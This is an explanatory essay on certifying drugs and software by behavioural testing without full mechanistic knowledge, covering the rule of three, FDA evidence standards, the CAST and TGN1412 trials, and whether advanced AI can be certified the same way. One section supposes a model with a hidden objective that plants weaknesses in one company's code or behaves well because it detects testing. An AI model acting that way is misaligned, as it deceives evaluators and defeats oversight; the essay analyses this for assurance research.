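# Certifying drugs, aircraft and software without fully understanding them, and whether advanced AI can be certified the same way

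## What does it mean to certify a system without knowing how it works?

Certification is a formal decision by an authorised body that a system meets a stated standard for a stated use. A medicines regulator decides that a drug may be sold for a particular disease, and an aviation authority decides that a type of aircraft may carry passengers. Both require assurance, which means the evidence and argument that justify confidence in a claim about a system, but neither requires a complete account of how the system works. Doctors prescribe lithium, for example, although nobody has established exactly how it acts. In *Mystery Mechanisms*, Lewis quotes the pharmaceutical chemist Peter Imming as saying that medicine would have few drugs left if it gave up all those with unknown molecular mechanisms.

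### Watching a system and looking inside it

Behavioural evidence comes from what a system does when people test or use it, without reference to how it works inside. Mechanistic evidence is about the internal parts and causes that produce that behaviour.

Medicine distinguishes carefully between evidence that a treatment works and evidence of how it works. *The use of mechanistic evidence in drug approval* (Aronson, La Caze and colleagues, 2018) describes a mechanism as an arrangement of parts and activities that regularly produces the thing to be explained, as the heart's structure produces the pumping of blood. A clinical study measures who took a drug and who recovered, while a mechanistic study investigates the steps in between. If patients on the drug recover more often than patients on a dummy pill, there is reason to think that some mechanism links the drug to recovery, though the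 trial doesn't normally show how that mechanism works. Random allocation justifies this inference because, when chance alone decides who gets the drug, the two groups should not differ systematically in anything else. A difference in outcome therefore points to the drug. *The failure of drug repurposing for COVID-19* calls the randomised trial a "black-box tool" for this reason.

The definition of mechanistic evidence is much the same for AI. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) counts as mechanistic any analysis that traces a model's behaviour to its internal workings, as well as mathematical proofs that a safety property holds within part of the system.

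In practice, evidence from behavioural tests and evidence about mechanism depend on each other. The British Medical Research Council's vitamin study gave women folic acid to prevent defects of the neural tube, the structure in an embryo that becomes the brain and spinal cord. The women started taking it before they conceived, because the tube closes by about the 28th day of gestation, often before a woman knows she is pregnant. *Adding a ‘+’ to ‘EBM’ Is Insufficient and Misleading* points out that the same trial would have found no benefit if it had begun at the first antenatal visit, however many women had joined. Following the philosophers Illari and Russo, the article concludes that nobody can really appraise the two kinds of evidence separately. That seems too strong, since a reader who knows no embryology can still count the healthy births in each group. But the example does show that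 a behavioural test may succeed because of what someone knows about the mechanism, which in this case the investigators used to decide when treatment should start.

### How much is "knowing how it works"?

Understanding comes in degrees, and the gaps can be in different places. The common antidepressants called SSRIs block a protein that clears the chemical messenger serotonin from the gaps between nerve cells. Pharmacologists know this target well, but they still disagree about why blocking it should improve mood, or why the benefit usually takes weeks. Knowledge of how a drug moves through the body and what it does there is rarely complete at any stage, as Aronson and colleagues note, and it keeps growing after doctors begin to prescribe the drug.

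With software, an engineer may know every line of a program and still not foresee what it does. A clear example is the Busy Beaver problem in mathematics, which involves Turing machines, idealised computers that read and write symbols on a tape according to a fixed table of rules. A machine with five internal states and two symbols has a table of ten entries, which would fit on an index card. The problem is to find the longest time a machine of this size can run from a blank tape, counting only machines that eventually stop.

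In 1989 Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found a five-state Turing machine that stops after 47,176,870 steps. It took more than three decades to show that no other five-state machine runs longer before stopping, because many of them never stop, and that had to be proved. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) settled the question with a computer-checked proof that covers 181,385,789 machines. No general method worked for thirteen of those machines, so they needed individual proofs. One of the thirteen runs chaotically for more than 5.41 × 10^51 steps before it enters an endless loop. It is still unknown whether some six-state machines ever stop.

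The whole mechanism of these machines is on the card, yet their behaviour remained a mystery for decades. Reasoning from the rules eventually settled it, because no amount of running a machine can show that it never stops.

*Understanding* (Bloomfield, 2026), a paper on how engineers justify decisions about critical systems, lists doubts that remain even after a program has been proved correct: whether the mathematical model fits the world, whether the proven property is the one people wanted, and whether the proving tools work. Bloomfield treats understanding as grasping the system, its risks and the remaining uncertainty well enough for the decision at hand. On that view, whether a certifier understands a system depends on what the certifier is about to claim.

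### Failure rates and absences

Failure-rate claims should be distinguished from absence claims. A failure-rate claim is that a system fails no more often than a stated rate under stated conditions of use, for example, "This shutdown system fails on fewer than 1 in 1,000 demands." An absence claim is that a system completely lacks some property, such as an exploitable flaw, for example, "No input opens this program without the password."

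One counterexample disproves a claim that a system never does something, but passing a test only rules out a counterexample for the input tested. Proving the claim requires testing every possible input or reasoning about the system's internal workings, as the Busy Beaver mathematicians did. Showing that a system can do something is much easier. For example, one working computer virus written by a model is enough to show that the model can write one. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, sort AI safety claims along these lines. They accept behavioural evidence as sufficient for showing that a model has a capability and for putting bounds on its bias or robustness, but not for showing that it harbours no deception.

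### The rule of three

Failure-rate claims are where behavioural evidence does its best work, and the arithmetic is short. Let p be the unknown probability that a system fails on any one trial. The probability that it gets through one trial is 1 − p, and the probability that it gets through n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. Now look for the value of p at which a clean record would be a fairly surprising piece of luck, with a probability of only 5%:

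(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.0

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, if n independent trials show no failure, the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. For 3,000 trials without a failure, the rule gives an upper bound of 1 in 1,000, close to the exact value of 0.000998. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, tabulate the same figure for software that acts on demand. For 99% confidence they require 4,600 demands without a failure, because the natural logarithm of 0.01 is about −4.6. Lowering the bound tenfold takes ten times as many trials.

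The 95% means that if the true failure rate were 1 in 1,000 or worse, 3,000 trials in a row without a failure would happen at most about 5% of the time. To say there is a 95% chance that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, an assessor must also state how likely they thought different rates were before the test. If they thought every rate between 0 and 1 was equally likely, the chance would still be about 95%, but it would be lower if they had good reason to expect a bad system.

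Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues introduced surgeons to the rule of three in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), after noticing that some reported operations with no deaths or complications. They took the rule from a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley and recommended it for series of more than 30 patients. For a surgeon who has performed 60 operations without a complication, the rule gives an upper limit of 5% on the complication rate, at 95% confidence, so the risk could still be well above zero.

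### What the rule takes for granted

The derivation assumes that the trials resemble real use. Test cases must therefore be drawn at random from the system's operational profile, which is the range of situations that arise in use and how often each occurs. *Guidelines for Statistical Testing* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1997), written for suppliers to the European Space Agency, defines statistical testing as testing in which each case has the same probability of being selected as it has of occurring in service.

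Ladkin and Littlewood insist that the conditions in which software built up its operating record must be identical to those in which a customer will use it. They point out that some critical software has a maintenance mode, which a particular combination of inputs switches on and in which the software stops doing its normal job. The maker's operating records usually contain no trace of this mode, since nobody regards maintenance as ordinary operation. If a customer's equipment occasionally produces that combination, the software will occasionally fail, despite a spotless history under conditions that matched the customer's in every other respect. Software is prone to this because its behaviour does not vary smoothly. *Littlewood and Rushby’s Approach Through Specialist Architecture* describes such systems as full of sharp choice points, so that a small change in the inputs can produce a large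 change in behaviour.

The trials must also be independent, because the derivation multiplies their probabilities together. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, give the example of a self-driving car that makes several mistakes in a row after road conditions suddenly change. In an extreme case, 3,000 trials might consist of 100 batches of 30, with all the trials in a batch passing or failing together. The tester would then have only 100 independent results, and the bound would be 3 in 100 instead of 1 in 1,000.

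The system has to stay the same throughout testing and service, because test results for one version of a program do not automatically carry over to the next, however minor the update.

Testing also requires an oracle, the engineering term for the person or program that decides whether each trial succeeded or failed. Littlewood and Strigini warn that real oracles are usually imperfect. If the oracle catches only half of all failures, 3,000 trials with no detected failures support a bound of 1 in 500 on the failure rate. If it always misses one kind of failure, the trials support no bound on that kind.

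### Systems that nobody wrote

Engineers design the structure of a large AI model and write the code that runs it, but they do not write the rules by which it answers. Its answers depend on billions of numbers, called parameters, which start out more or less random. A training program shows the model a stretch of text, scores its guess at what comes next, and shifts each number slightly in the direction that would have improved the guess. After a vast number of repetitions, further training rewards answers that people or automated checks rate highly. The developers choose what to reward, and the training procedure finds numbers that produce rewarded answers. Anyone with access can read those numbers, but, as with the ten entries of a Busy Beaver machine, reading them gives hardly any idea of what the model will do.

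Training rewards outputs, so it cannot by itself distinguish between two sets of numbers that produce the same outputs for different reasons. A trained model can therefore have a hidden objective, which is a goal that it pursues in some situations but that its behaviour in tests does not reveal. For example, a model might write sound code in every evaluation but plant a weakness in one particular company's software. It might behave well in tests because it can detect that it is being tested, or merely because that company never comes up in them. Either way, it resembles the software with the maintenance mode, except that no developer added the hidden behaviour or knows the combination that triggers it.

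Certifying that a model has no hidden objective means claiming that something is absent, and passing every test may be no evidence for that claim. Tests can detect ordinary failures: a system that fails once in 100 trials has less than one chance in a trillion of passing 3,000 in a row, so a system that does pass them almost certainly fails less often than that. But a model with a perfectly concealed objective is just as sure to pass all 3,000 as a model without one. An assessor who put the chance of a hidden objective at 10% before testing should still put it at 10% after the model passes 3,000 tests, or three million. Seth and Sankarapu base their argument on this point. It holds only to the extent that the model conceals its objective, because a model that sometimes slips leaves evidence that a tester can find. How well real models could conceal an objective is an empirical question.

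Some people argue that society can trust AI on the basis of its behaviour, because many drugs and aircraft have been certified with only a partial understanding of how they work, and careful testing gave usable bounds on the risk. Others, such as Seth and Sankarapu, reject the comparison, arguing that physics or chemistry limits what an aircraft or a medical device can do and that advanced AI does not yet come with such limits. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of models, predicts that mechanistic analysis will remain indispensable in the near term, but reports no consensus in the field on whether better training will eventually make it unnecessary. So the question is what made behavioural evidence good enough for drugs and aircraft, and whether the same things are true of AI.

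## How can a drug be approved when its mechanism is unknown?

American law requires the maker of a new drug to show that the drug works, but not how it works. Until 1962 a company had to show only that its drug was safe. Congress passed the Kefauver-Harris Amendments that year, after the sedative thalidomide had caused severe limb defects in thousands of babies, most of them outside the United States. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the American medicines regulator, still requires "substantial evidence" of effectiveness, a standard that the International Bar Association's *FDA's Departure from conventional policymaking procedures* traces to those amendments.

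The law defines substantial evidence as adequate and well-controlled investigations from which qualified experts could fairly conclude that a drug does what its maker claims when patients use it as the label directs (quoted in a lawyers' commentary, Mondaq's *FDA Emphasizes Totality-of-the-evidence Approach In Revised “substantial Evidence” Draft Guidance For Drugs*, 2026). The definition does not mention a mechanism. If nobody knows how a drug acts, the FDA's labelling rules require the label to say so, as the label for lithium does.

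According to Mondaq's *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance On Demonstrating Substantial Evidence Of Effectiveness* (2026), the regulations also explain that investigations need controls so that investigators can separate the drug's effect from spontaneous changes in the disease, the placebo effect and biased observation. The regulations therefore list features that each rule out some other explanation for patients' improvement, such as a clear protocol, a suitable control group, unbiased assignment of patients and reliable measures of response.

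### Why random allocation is enough

Suppose 2,000 people have a disease. Of these, 400 are frail and have a 30% chance of dying within a year, while the other 1,600 have a 5% chance. Half of the 2,000 take a pill that, unknown to anyone, does nothing. Doctors prefer to give it to patients who look strong enough for it, so the 1,000 people who take it include only 100 frail ones, while the 1,000 who don't take it include 300. On average, 75 people will die in the group that takes the pill and 125 in the other group, so the pill will appear to have saved 50 lives.

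An investigator who suspected this could compare frail patients only with other frail patients, but that solves the problem only for differences that somebody has thought of and measured. Random allocation also balances the differences that nobody has measured. If a computer randomly picks the 1,000 patients who get the pill, that group will nearly always include between 180 and 220 frail people. Random selection spreads differences in genes, diet and undiagnosed illnesses across the groups in the same way.

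Each patient would have one outcome with the pill and one without it, and nobody can observe both. But because patients were assigned to the groups by lot, those who got the pill are a fair sample of how all 2,000 would have done with it, and those who got a dummy pill are a fair sample of how all 2,000 would have done without it. The difference between the groups therefore estimates the pill's average effect, without requiring any knowledge of what the pill does inside the body. The investigators must still treat, follow and assess both groups alike after the draw, so they try to keep patients and doctors from knowing who has the real pill.

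Now suppose that investigators test a different drug in this way. Of the 1,000 patients on the dummy pill, 100 die, and of the 1,000 on the drug, 70 die. The risks are 10% and 7%, so the risk difference is 3 percentage points. Some of that could be luck, including an unlucky split of frail patients. The standard error measures how much the difference would typically vary from one such trial to another:

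√(0.10 × 0.90 / 1,000 + 0.07 × 0.93 / 1,000) ≈ 0.01245

The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the result:

0.03 ± 1.96 × 0.01245, or about 0.6 to 5.4 percentage points

Intervals calculated this way contain the true difference in about 95% of trials. Since this one excludes zero, the trial is reasonable evidence that the drug prevents deaths, probably between 6 and 54 for every 1,000 patients treated.

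The result is an average, so the drug could harm some patients even if it helps on average. The result also may not hold for people unlike those who enrolled. And 1,000 patients are too few to rule out rare harms. If none of them suffers liver failure, the true rate could still be as high as 3 in 1,000, by the rule of three. This is one reason regulators keep monitoring a drug after they approve it.

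### How many drugs lack a known mechanism?

A drug's target is the molecule it acts on to produce its benefit. *Identifying Mechanism-of-Action Targets for Drugs and Probes* (Gregori-Puigjané et al., 2012) cites earlier estimates that 7% of approved drugs have no known primary target and that up to 18% lack a well-defined mechanism. Gregori-Puigjané and colleagues used software to predict targets from the drugs' chemistry. For many drugs the target was surprisingly easy to find, and a literature search usually showed that other researchers had already identified it but the databases had missed it. Only 13 FDA-approved drugs were left without a known target. Among drugs approved anywhere in the world, the number fell from 352 (25%) to 44 (4%). For at least seven drugs with no reasonable target in the literature, laboratory experiments confirmed the software's predictions.

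Later counts depend on how strictly researchers define a target. *A comprehensive map of molecular drug targets* (Santos, Ursu and colleagues, 2016) reports targets for 1,578 of 1,669 drugs, leaving about one in twenty without any. It counts a molecule as a target only if there is evidence that the molecule contributes to the drug's benefit, which is often hard to establish. Antipsychotics, for instance, seem to work largely by blocking one type of dopamine receptor, but they also bind tightly to several other receptors, and it is still unclear whether binding to those helps the patient.

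A drug's target can be known while its mechanism is not, as the SSRI antidepressants show. Lewis quotes Peter Imming as saying that few drugs would survive a ban on unknown mechanisms. That is hard to reconcile with a count of 13 unless he meant the whole path from molecule to recovery, in which case he may well be right. Paracetamol has been widely used since the 1950s, and pharmacologists still disagree about how much of its pain relief comes from weakly blocking the enzymes that make prostaglandins, and how much from a breakdown product that acts in the brain and spinal cord.

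Many drugs come from research that didn't begin with a target. In *How were new medicines discovered?*, Swinney and Anthony (2011) looked at 259 drugs that the FDA approved between 1999 and 2008. Of these, 50 were small-molecule drugs that worked in a new way. Of those 50, 17 came from target-based research and 28 from phenotypic screening, in which researchers look for compounds that have a desired effect on cells or animals and work out the target later, if ever.

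### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

In the 1980s many doctors prescribed the drugs encainide and flecainide to heart attack survivors because the mechanistic argument for them looked excellent. Survivors often get extra heartbeats that start in the heart's lower chambers, and those who get many are more likely to die suddenly when the heart's rhythm fails. Both drugs suppress the extra beats, so doctors expected them to prevent sudden deaths.

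The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, which began in 1987, tested the argument under favourable conditions. Investigators first gave each patient one of the drugs and checked that it suppressed the extra beats. Only patients who responded entered the main trial, where the investigators randomly assigned them to the drug or a placebo. So the first step of the supposed mechanism had already worked in every patient they randomised. The investigators had originally planned a one-sided statistical test, which looks only for benefit.

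They stopped giving encainide and flecainide in 1989 because too many patients were dying. Echt, Liebson and colleagues (1991), in *Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo*, report the deaths over an average of ten months:

| | Encainide or flecainide | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 755 | 743 |
| Deaths from arrhythmia | 43 | 16 |
| Deaths from other heart causes | 17 | 5 |
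| Deaths from other causes | 3 | 5 |
| All deaths | 63 | 26 |

The death rate was 8.3% on the drugs and 3.5% on placebo. The difference is 4.8 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2.5 to 7.2, calculated as for the imaginary trial above. Roughly one extra patient died for every 21 who took the drugs. The trial continued with a third drug, moricizine, and its investigators stopped that part early too. In the first two weeks of treatment, 17 of 665 patients on moricizine died or had a cardiac arrest, compared with 3 of 660 without it.

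The drugs did suppress extra heartbeats, but they also slowed the electrical signal through the heart muscle, which can set off a fatal rhythm in a damaged heart. This is now the usual explanation for the deaths, though Echt and colleagues wrote at the time that they did not know why the drugs killed people.

Both drugs would have looked very successful in a randomised trial that counted extra heartbeats, so the case does not simply show that behavioural evidence was right and mechanistic evidence was wrong. Cardiologists relied on their theory of the mechanism to infer that fewer extra beats would mean fewer deaths, and nobody could check that inference without counting deaths.

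### What doctors and regulators use mechanisms for

Trials can't answer every question about a drug, and much of what they leave open depends on mechanistic knowledge. Before a drug's first trial, researchers use animal studies and what they know of its action to choose a safe first dose. Later, doctors have to adjust doses for patients unlike those in the trials. Nobody knows exactly how lithium steadies mood, but doctors know that the kidneys remove it from the blood and that a helpful dose is not far below a poisonous one. They therefore measure its level in the blood and are careful with patients who have weak kidneys or take diuretics that make the body retain lithium.

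How paracetamol causes harm is better understood than how it relieves pain. The liver turns a small part of each dose into a toxic substance, which it neutralises with glutathione. An overdose uses up the glutathione, so doctors treat overdoses with acetylcysteine, which the body uses to make more glutathione.

Knowing a drug's mechanism also helps investigators choose patients for trials, which Santos and colleagues give as one reason for defining drug targets properly. The cancer drug trastuzumab attaches to HER2, a protein that about one in five breast cancers produces in excess. Suppose a similar drug cut deaths by 10 percentage points in patients with those cancers and did nothing for other patients. In a trial open to all breast cancer patients, the average benefit would be 2 points. Detecting it would take about 25 times as many patients as a trial limited to those with excess HER2,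 and in a smaller trial the drug might well look useless.

To apply a trial's result to patients whom no trial included, a doctor needs a bridge assumption, which is an assumption that justifies drawing conclusions about use from test results. For example, the FDA can accept adult trials as evidence that a drug works in children if the disease and the drug's effects are similar enough in both. The FDA's *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026) also includes a way to approve a new dose or a new group of patients based on a drug's known effectiveness, where this is scientifically justified. That justification usually has to come from pharmacology, because randomly assigning adults to treatments doesn't show whether children would respond the same way.

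### Does a causal claim need a mechanism?

Some philosophers think that mechanisms are needed earlier, to establish that a treatment works at all. Russo and Williamson (2007), in *Interpreting Causality in the Health Sciences*, argue that a causal claim in medicine normally needs evidence both that the cause makes a difference to the effect and that a mechanism connects them. A correlation might come from chance or a hidden difference between groups, and even when a mechanism is known, another mechanism might cancel it out, as happened with the heart drugs.

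People often cite the case of Ignaz Semmelweis to support this view. In the 1840s he sharply reduced deaths from childbed fever in a Vienna maternity clinic by making doctors wash their hands in chlorinated lime. Many of his colleagues rejected the finding, partly because he had no mechanism they could accept. Their reaction shows that doctors wanted a mechanism, but they were wrong to reject the finding and women went on dying, so the case is a poor example of how medicine ought to proceed.

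Howick (2011) replies in *Exposing the Vanities—and a Qualified Defense—of Mechanistic Reasoning in Health Care Decision Making* that good comparative studies can establish an effect by themselves. He argues that mechanistic reasoning deserves weight only when the chain from treatment to outcome has no important gaps and the reasoner allows for the body's complexity. The argument for the heart drugs meets neither condition.

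Much of the dispute is about what "evidence of a mechanism" means. If it means good reason to think that some mechanism exists, a well-run randomised trial provides it, and the FDA already complies with the Russo-Williamson thesis. If it means knowledge of the actual steps, the thesis seems too strict. Doctors had good reason to believe that aspirin relieves pain before 1971, when John Vane showed that it blocks the production of prostaglandins. And although Echt and colleagues could not explain the deaths in their trial, it would have been absurd to keep prescribing the drugs until somebody could. Russo and Williamson have a stronger case about patients outside the trial, who may differ from those in it.

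### One trial or two

For decades the FDA generally took the law to require two successful trials. In 1997 Congress allowed it to accept one trial together with "confirmatory evidence", which can include evidence about the drug's mechanism. In February 2026 the FDA's commissioner, Martin Makary, and its head of biologics, Vinay Prasad, announced that this would become the norm. In *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval*, Prasad and Makary (2026) argue that researchers now understand biology well enough that a second trial is just one of many ways to make a result credible. They add that the FDA may still ask for more trials when a drug's mechanism is vague.

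An inert substance has a 250 in 10,000 chance of passing one trial by luck and a 6 in 10,000 chance of passing two. But patients are affected by the share of passing drugs that are useless, which also depends on how many candidates were useless to begin with. If 100 of 1,000 candidate drugs work, and trials detect a working drug 90% of the time, one trial each would pass 90 working drugs and about 22 useless ones, so a fifth of the drugs that passed would be useless. Requiring a second trial would cut that share to under 1%. If companies instead used their knowledge of mechanisms to pick better candidates, so that 500 of the 1,000 worked, the share would be below 3% after only one trial.

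Mechanistic evidence can partly substitute for a second trial, provided it identifies drugs that work. Cardiologists in the 1980s would have greatly overestimated the odds that encainide and flecainide would work. The FDA addressed the same problem in its draft guidance of June 2026, warning that the usual statistical threshold may be too weak when a drug seemed unlikely to work before the trial.

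One trial is less clearly the official default than the February article suggests. The June draft explains how companies can rely on a single rigorous trial with confirmatory evidence. One of the two legal commentaries cited above calls this the new default, while the other finds no explicit endorsement of a new default. The draft is not binding and "does not establish any rights for any person". Makary and Prasad both left the agency in the spring. *Diamantas backtracks on Makary’s policies issued in journal articles* (Al-Faruque, 2026) reports that in July the acting commissioner, Kyle Diamantas, told a member of Congress that two of the pair's earlier journal articles were not FDA policy. The February article on single trials was not one of those two, but it also appeared in a journal.

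In practice, the change began years ago. *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals* (Kaplan, 2026) reports that the most common number of studies supporting a new drug's approval fell to one in 2017. Kaplan worries that this weakens the evidence for safety and effectiveness.

### Treatments for a handful of patients

For some diseases even one ordinary trial is impossible. A mutation may affect only a few people in the world, and gene editing can now produce a treatment for that mutation alone. In February 2026 the FDA published draft guidance on such cases, *Considerations for the Use of the Plausible Mechanism Framework* (2026), which describes how a company could provide substantial evidence with very few patients. According to Mondaq's *FDA Advances A "Plausible Mechanism" Framework For Rare Disease Drug Development* (2026), the draft creates neither a new pathway nor a new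 standard, although Makary and Prasad had earlier called the framework a new pathway.

The company must identify the abnormality that causes the disease, show that the treatment acts on that cause or something close to it, and confirm that the drug reached its target or that the gene edit succeeded. It also needs good records of how the disease progresses without treatment, which can take the place of a placebo group. For traditional approval, patients must do better than expected from those records, or improve on a biomarker known to predict such a benefit.

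The model case is a baby known as KJ, who had a severe inherited deficiency of an enzyme called CPS1. His doctors had a gene-editing treatment made for his mutation. Fierce Biotech's *FDA illuminates new approval pathway for bespoke gene editing therapies* reports that the treatment edited 42% of liver cells in mice, and that Makary and Prasad pointed to the well-documented course of the disease. A single patient's improvement is informative if untreated patients reliably get worse, but it might mean nothing if the disease varies a lot from one patient to the next. Patient groups object that requiring a well-documented course could exclude many rare diseases, since often nobody has followed enough patients to know how the disease usually develops, according to Friends of Cancer Research's *US FDA’s Plausible Mechanism Framework May Exclude Patients It Aims To Help*.

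This reasoning differs in two important ways from the reasoning behind encainide and flecainide, which also had their intended first effect, suppressing extra heartbeats. The framework is for diseases whose cause is already established, whereas cardiologists mistook extra heartbeats, a warning sign, for a cause of death. The first patients to receive a treatment must also still show some benefit.

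The FDA said in February that a well-supported mechanism could justify adding versions of a treatment for mutations that the original trial did not include. In late October 2026 it published further draft guidance on how one application could cover a whole set of gene-editing products. BioSpace's *Plug-and-play gene therapy* (2026) quotes analysts who expect that, once a company has established a shared design and laboratory tests that predict clinical benefit, new versions could rely mainly on laboratory evidence. Here mechanism comes closest to replacing trials, but this approach assumes that each new version will behave like those already tried in patients. That is easier to believe of the parts that stay the same than of the guide molecule, which changes with each version. The guide directs the editor to its place in the genome, so a new guide can also cause edits at unintended sites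 that earlier versions did not affect.

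## What did the TGN1412 trial show about predicting harm before the first human dose?

Researchers have to choose a new drug's first human dose before anyone has observed its effects in a person. In March 2006, at Northwick Park Hospital in London, the first human dose of an antibody called TGN1412 nearly killed six healthy men.

### What the antibody was meant to do

TGN1412 is an antibody, a protein that attaches to a particular molecule. It attached to CD28, a receptor on T cells, which are white blood cells that direct and carry out immune attacks. *Dynamics of a Cytokine Storm* explains that a T cell normally needs two signals to become active. One comes through the cell's main receptor when it recognises foreign material, such as a piece of a virus, and the other comes through CD28. TGN1412 stimulated CD28 so strongly that T cells became active without the first signal.

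TeGenero, the small German company behind the drug, expected it to be safe because regulatory T cells restrain other T cells. When researchers gave antibodies of this kind to animals, many T cells became active, but regulatory T cells multiplied and quickly brought the activity under control, according to *Cancer immunotherapy trials*. TeGenero therefore hoped to treat rheumatoid arthritis, in which the immune system attacks the joints, and a form of leukaemia. After the disaster, Müller, van den Brandt and colleagues found that a comparable antibody strongly activated T cells in rats without causing a reaction like the one in London.

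### The morning of the trial

*Cytokine Storm in a Phase 1 Trial of the Anti-CD28 Monoclonal Antibody* (Suntharalingam, Perry and colleagues, 2006), written by the doctors who later treated the men, gives an hour-by-hour account of the trial. Six men received the drug and two received saline. Starting at 8 a.m., staff began a new infusion every 10 minutes, and all eight men had finished by about 9.15. The earliest severe headache came 50 minutes after an infusion, and within 95 minutes all six men on the drug had back pain. Staff could therefore have seen the first sign of trouble no earlier than 8.50, when the sixth infusion was due. Waiting two hours after each infusion would have limited the harm to one man.

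The men were having a cytokine storm. Cytokines are proteins that carry signals between cells, and some cause inflammation. The median level of one of these, TNF-α, rose from 2.8 picograms per millilitre of blood to 1,760 within an hour and 4,676 within four. The men's blood pressure fell, and after five hours one showed signs of respiratory failure. Within eight hours the median count of lymphocytes, the white blood cells that include T cells, had dropped by about 97%. The doctors on duty didn't know this, because under the trial's protocol the blood samples went to an outside laboratory.

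One man needed a ventilator twelve hours after his infusion. Doctors moved the other five to intensive care four hours later, fearing they would deteriorate too. All six needed dialysis and spent 4 to 21 days in intensive care. They all survived, although Outsourcing-Pharma's *Duff reports on clinical trial safety* (2006) records that surgeons had to amputate fingers and toes. Regulators tested the same batch and found no contamination and no error in how the drug had been made or administered.

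### How the company chose the dose

TeGenero had given cynomolgus monkeys up to 50 mg of TGN1412 per kilogram of body weight without observing harm. The FDA had published a standard method in 2005 for converting such a figure into a first human dose. The method corrects for body size using typical ratios of weight to surface area, which are 12 for a monkey and 37 for an adult human:

50 × 12/37 ≈ 16 mg/kg

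It then divides the result by a safety factor of at least 10, in case people are more sensitive than the animals:

16/10 = 1.6 mg/kg

For large proteins such as antibodies, the method also allowed companies to skip the correction for body size, and doing so would have given a dose of 5 mg/kg. TeGenero chose 0.1 mg/kg, or about 7 mg for a man weighing 70 kg. This was a sixteenth of the corrected dose and a 500th of the dose that the monkeys had tolerated. The company had followed the rules of the time and was more cautious than they required.

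But a safety factor only accounts for differences in sensitivity. Dividing by 10 makes sense if people might react to a tenth of the dose that affects monkeys. If monkeys can't have the reaction at all, the highest dose they tolerate doesn't indicate a safe human dose, whatever number the company divides it by.

### Why the monkeys gave no warning

Monkeys seemed suitable because TGN1412 attached to their CD28 and made their T cells multiply. The usual explanation for what went wrong comes from a 2010 study by David Eastwood and colleagues at Britain's National Institute for Biological Standards and Control. They looked at effector memory T cells, which have responded to an infection before and can release cytokines quickly when they meet it again. The helper type of these cells carries CD28 in people but not in cynomolgus or rhesus monkeys, so in the monkeys the antibody had nothing to attach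 to on the cells that caused most of the damage in the volunteers. *Translational Rodent Models for Research on Parasitic Protozoa* gives the same explanation and adds that nobody knew of this difference in 2006. Tests in laboratory rodents probably missed the danger because the animals live in clean cages and catch few infections, so they have few memory T cells.

A larger monkey study would hardly have helped. The drug harmed all six men who received it, so the reaction was not a rare one that a small sample might miss. The monkeys lacked CD28 on the relevant cells, so testing a thousand of them would have given the same false reassurance as testing a few dozen.

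The one hint of danger was that some monkeys had released low levels of cytokines. *TGN1412: From Discovery to Disaster* argues that this should have made the company more careful. The hint's importance is easier to see now than it was then, because the monkeys did not become ill.

### Why human cells missed it too

Testing TGN1412 on human cells before the trial might not have revealed the danger. Scientists at the National Institute for Biological Standards and Control ran such tests afterward, and the first results looked harmless. According to Outsourcing-Pharma's *Northwick trial tragedy* (2007), the drug did not make human blood release a surge of cytokines or make lymphocytes multiply. The scientists concluded that attachment to CD28 alone could not explain the volunteers' reactions.

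The result changed when researchers fixed the antibody to a surface. Stebbings and colleagues (2007), in *“Cytokine storm” in the phase I trial of monoclonal antibody TGN1412*, report that human white blood cells then released large amounts of cytokines and multiplied rapidly. This is probably because an antibody held in place can pull many CD28 molecules together, which produces a much stronger signal than a free-floating antibody does. In the body, receptors on other cells can hold the antibody by its stem, the Fc region. *Living in LALA land* (2024) suggests that researchers underestimated the role of these receptors. Later work in Germany also found that T cells taken from the bloodstream respond more weakly to the drug than T cells that have been in close contact with other cells, as they are in tissue.

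So a test can use the right species and still leave out something that matters. The scientists who fixed the antibody to a surface also had a great advantage over TeGenero, because they already knew which reaction they were looking for and could keep changing the test until it appeared.

The case counts against relying on either behavioural evidence or mechanistic theory alone. The monkey studies provided behavioural evidence from a proxy, and they misled TeGenero because of a mechanistic difference between monkeys and people. TeGenero also had a theory of how the drug worked, but this did not prevent the harm either. The theory and the animal tests seemed to support each other, but their agreement was weaker evidence than it appeared because much of the evidence for the theory also came from animals and could miss the same differences between animals and people.

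### Starting from the smallest expected effect

The British government appointed a group of experts under Gordon Duff, a professor of molecular medicine, to recommend changes. Its final report made 22 recommendations (Day, 2006, *Duff's report calls for changes in way drugs are tested*). For trials like the one at Northwick Park, the group proposed dosing one person first and waiting long enough for any reaction to develop (Pharmafile, *Tighter safeguards proposed for high-risk clinical trials*). It also recommended independent scientific advice before trials of high-risk drugs and better access to information about unpublished trials, according to Applied Clinical Trials.

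The European Medicines Agency turned much of this into a guideline in 2007. For high-risk drugs, it told companies to work out the minimal anticipated biological effect level (MABEL), the lowest dose they expect to have any effect in people. If this gave a lower starting dose than the traditional method, they should normally use it. The agency also told them to leave an adequate interval between dosing the first few people.

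A rough calculation shows how much difference the new starting point could make. Seven milligrams of TGN1412 in about 2.5 litres of blood plasma gives a concentration of about 19 nanomoles per litre. The antibody occupies half of the available CD28 receptors at about 1.9 nanomoles per litre. If C is the concentration and K is the concentration that fills half the receptors, the share filled is

C/(C + K) = 19/(19 + 1.9) ≈ 91%

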